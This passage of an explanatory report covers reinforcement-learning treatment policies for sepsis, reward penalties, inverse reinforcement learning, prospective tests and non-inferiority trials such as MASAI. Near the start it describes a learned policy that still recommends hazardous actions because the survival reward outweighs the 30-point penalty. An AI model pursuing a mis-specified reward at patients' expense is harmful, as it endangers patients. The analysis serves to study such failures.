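Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. The number of hazardous decisions fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' total. The improvement came from specifying the hazards explicitly, which is not done when the only reward is for survival. But the retrained policy still recommended a hazardous action at one decision point in 52.

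The size of the penalty partly explains this. Survival and death differ by 200 points in the original reward, so, ignoring discounting, a predicted increase of more than 15 percentage points in the chance of survival outweighs the 30-point penalty for a hazardous action. Banning the action would prevent this, but it would also forbid some justified treatment. Festor and colleagues note, for example, that doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages.

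For the same reason, the clinicians' rates of hazardous decisions probably overstate their errors. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and some patients were at the end of life. Festor and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions they labelled hazardous led to worse outcomes.

They again estimated the policies' overall value, with medians of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. If survival and death still counted as +100 and −100, a value of 0 would mean that about half of the clinicians' patients died, but only about a fifth did. The hazard counts are much better evidence than these values because anyone can check them against the records.

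### Rewards inferred from clinical records

Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle recover aims that a survival reward omits, such as avoiding fluid overload or sparing a patient a painful procedure. *A reinforcement learning-guided interpretable method for postoperative sepsis prediction* summarises an earlier deep inverse reinforcement learning method for sepsis, whose treatment policies were reportedly more efficient and reliable than the clinicians'. *Smart Imitator* combines imitation of imperfect clinicians with inverse reinforcement learning for sepsis and diabetes. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) draws treatment objectives from the written notes in patient records.

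Narratives could be valuable because they sometimes give the reason for a decision, which doses alone do not. That reason can reverse what a learner should infer from the doses. For example, when doctors judge further treatment futile, they stop vasopressors, and the patient soon dies. Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude such patients because the doctors were no longer aiming for survival. A learner that infers the reward from doses alone might assign a high reward to stopping vasopressors in the sickest patients, and it would reward clinicians' systematic errors in the same way.

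Inferring the reward does not solve the other problems. *Smart Imitator* still uses importance sampling to compare its policy with the clinicians', so it needs patients whose treatment matched what the policy would choose, and complete records of what the doctors knew. Any claim that the policy is better than the clinicians also depends on whether the inferred reward is right. The evaluations of these policies are retrospective, and none of the policies appears to have been tested prospectively.

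### Prospective tests so far

The AI Clinician, which has a specified reward, has gone further. According to a trial-registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, its developers first ran it in "shadow mode", showing its output on batches of patient data to off-duty intensive-care doctors. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes the next study, in which the software was to run in real time in four British intensive-care units. The study aimed to confirm that the software works reliably, not to test whether it improves patient outcomes. A registry copy, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists a planned enrolment of 64 patients and an unknown status, with no update since February 2023.

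Other tests measure doctors' reactions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect prescribing. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* proposes a "Clinician Turing Test", in which clinicians try to distinguish a different system's recommendations from human decisions. The Turing test could catch bizarre advice before it reaches a patient, but a system that copies clinicians' harmful habits would pass.

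Evidence on deaths comes mainly from warning systems, which do not choose treatments. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes a multi-site study of the sepsis alert TREWS with more than 590,000 patient encounters. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. But response times were not randomized, so part of the difference may reflect which patients received a prompt response.

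### Non-inferiority trials

Medicine has an established way to test whether something new is about as good as current practice. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new treatment or the existing one, the comparator, and decide in advance how much worse a result they would accept. This is the margin $M$. If $p_L$ and $p_D$ are the death rates with the new system and with clinicians alone, the trial succeeds when

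$$\text{upper confidence limit of }(p_L-p_D)\;<\;M.$$

For a sepsis policy, suppose 20% of patients die under usual care and the margin is two percentage points. If the policy and usual care are equally good, the trial needs about 6,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of success at the usual confidence level. Random assignment balances unrecorded differences between patients on average, so a hidden confounder can't systematically favour one group.

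The margin makes sense only if the comparator's benefit is established. Suppose a drug is believed to reduce mortality from 30% to 20%. A replacement accepted under a margin of 10 percentage points could be no better than no treatment. If earlier trials show with confidence only that the drug saves at least 4 patients per hundred, a margin of 2 points preserves half of that benefit. This is hard to apply to fluids in sepsis because doctors still disagree about how much fluid helps. A hospital could still learn that the policy is no worse than its present care, but that would not show that either one benefits patients.

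A badly run trial can also make a harmful system look acceptable. If the policy would raise mortality by 5 percentage points but doctors follow it for only a fifth of patients, the trial would show a difference of 1 point, which is within the margin. A non-inferiority trial therefore has to record how often doctors followed the policy's advice.

The Swedish MASAI trial, whose main result appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026, applied the method to an AI system. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. With AI, radiologists used the system to help read the images and to determine whether one or two of them read each case. Without it, two radiologists read every case. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65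 to 1.18). The trial succeeded because the upper end of that interval was below 1.20, the 20% increase that the margin allowed.

It succeeded narrowly. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit of the confidence interval above 1.20. The result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

| Condition | Demonstrator-relative bound | MASAI |
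|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Recorded demonstrators, or the best policy under their inferred reward | Two radiologists per image, in the same screening programme |
| Quantity | Expected return | Interval cancers |
| Acceptable shortfall | $\epsilon$, in units of reward | A 20% increase, fixed in advance |
| Source of the result | A calculation from recordings | Follow-up of randomly assigned women |
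| Uncertainty covered | Sampling error or the choice of reward function, depending on the method | Chance differences between the two groups |
| Comparator's own benefit | Needs separate evidence | Earlier trials of breast screening |

The trial did not require an inferred reward, a prior or a model of how cancer develops, but it took two years of follow-up and required radiologists to remain responsible for every reading. Interval cancers are also only a stand-in for deaths. As with the lifting robot, a bound could help researchers choose which policy to test.

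Both methods allow standards to drift. Suppose each new sepsis policy is compared with its predecessor and is truly 1.5 percentage points worse. With a margin of 2 points, every one could pass a large enough trial, yet after five replacements mortality would have risen from 20% to 27.5%. The same happens with bounds if each system learns from recordings of the one before:

$$V^{0}-V^{n}\;\le\;\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2+\dots+\epsilon_n.$$

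Here $V^0$ is the original clinicians' return and $V^n$ is the $n$-th system's, all under the same reward. To prevent drift, assessors can keep the original clinicians as the comparator or require each new system to preserve a fixed share of the benefit established in the first trials. In a hospital that has relied on such systems for years, the original comparator may no longer exist, because the doctors have become used to the systems' advice.
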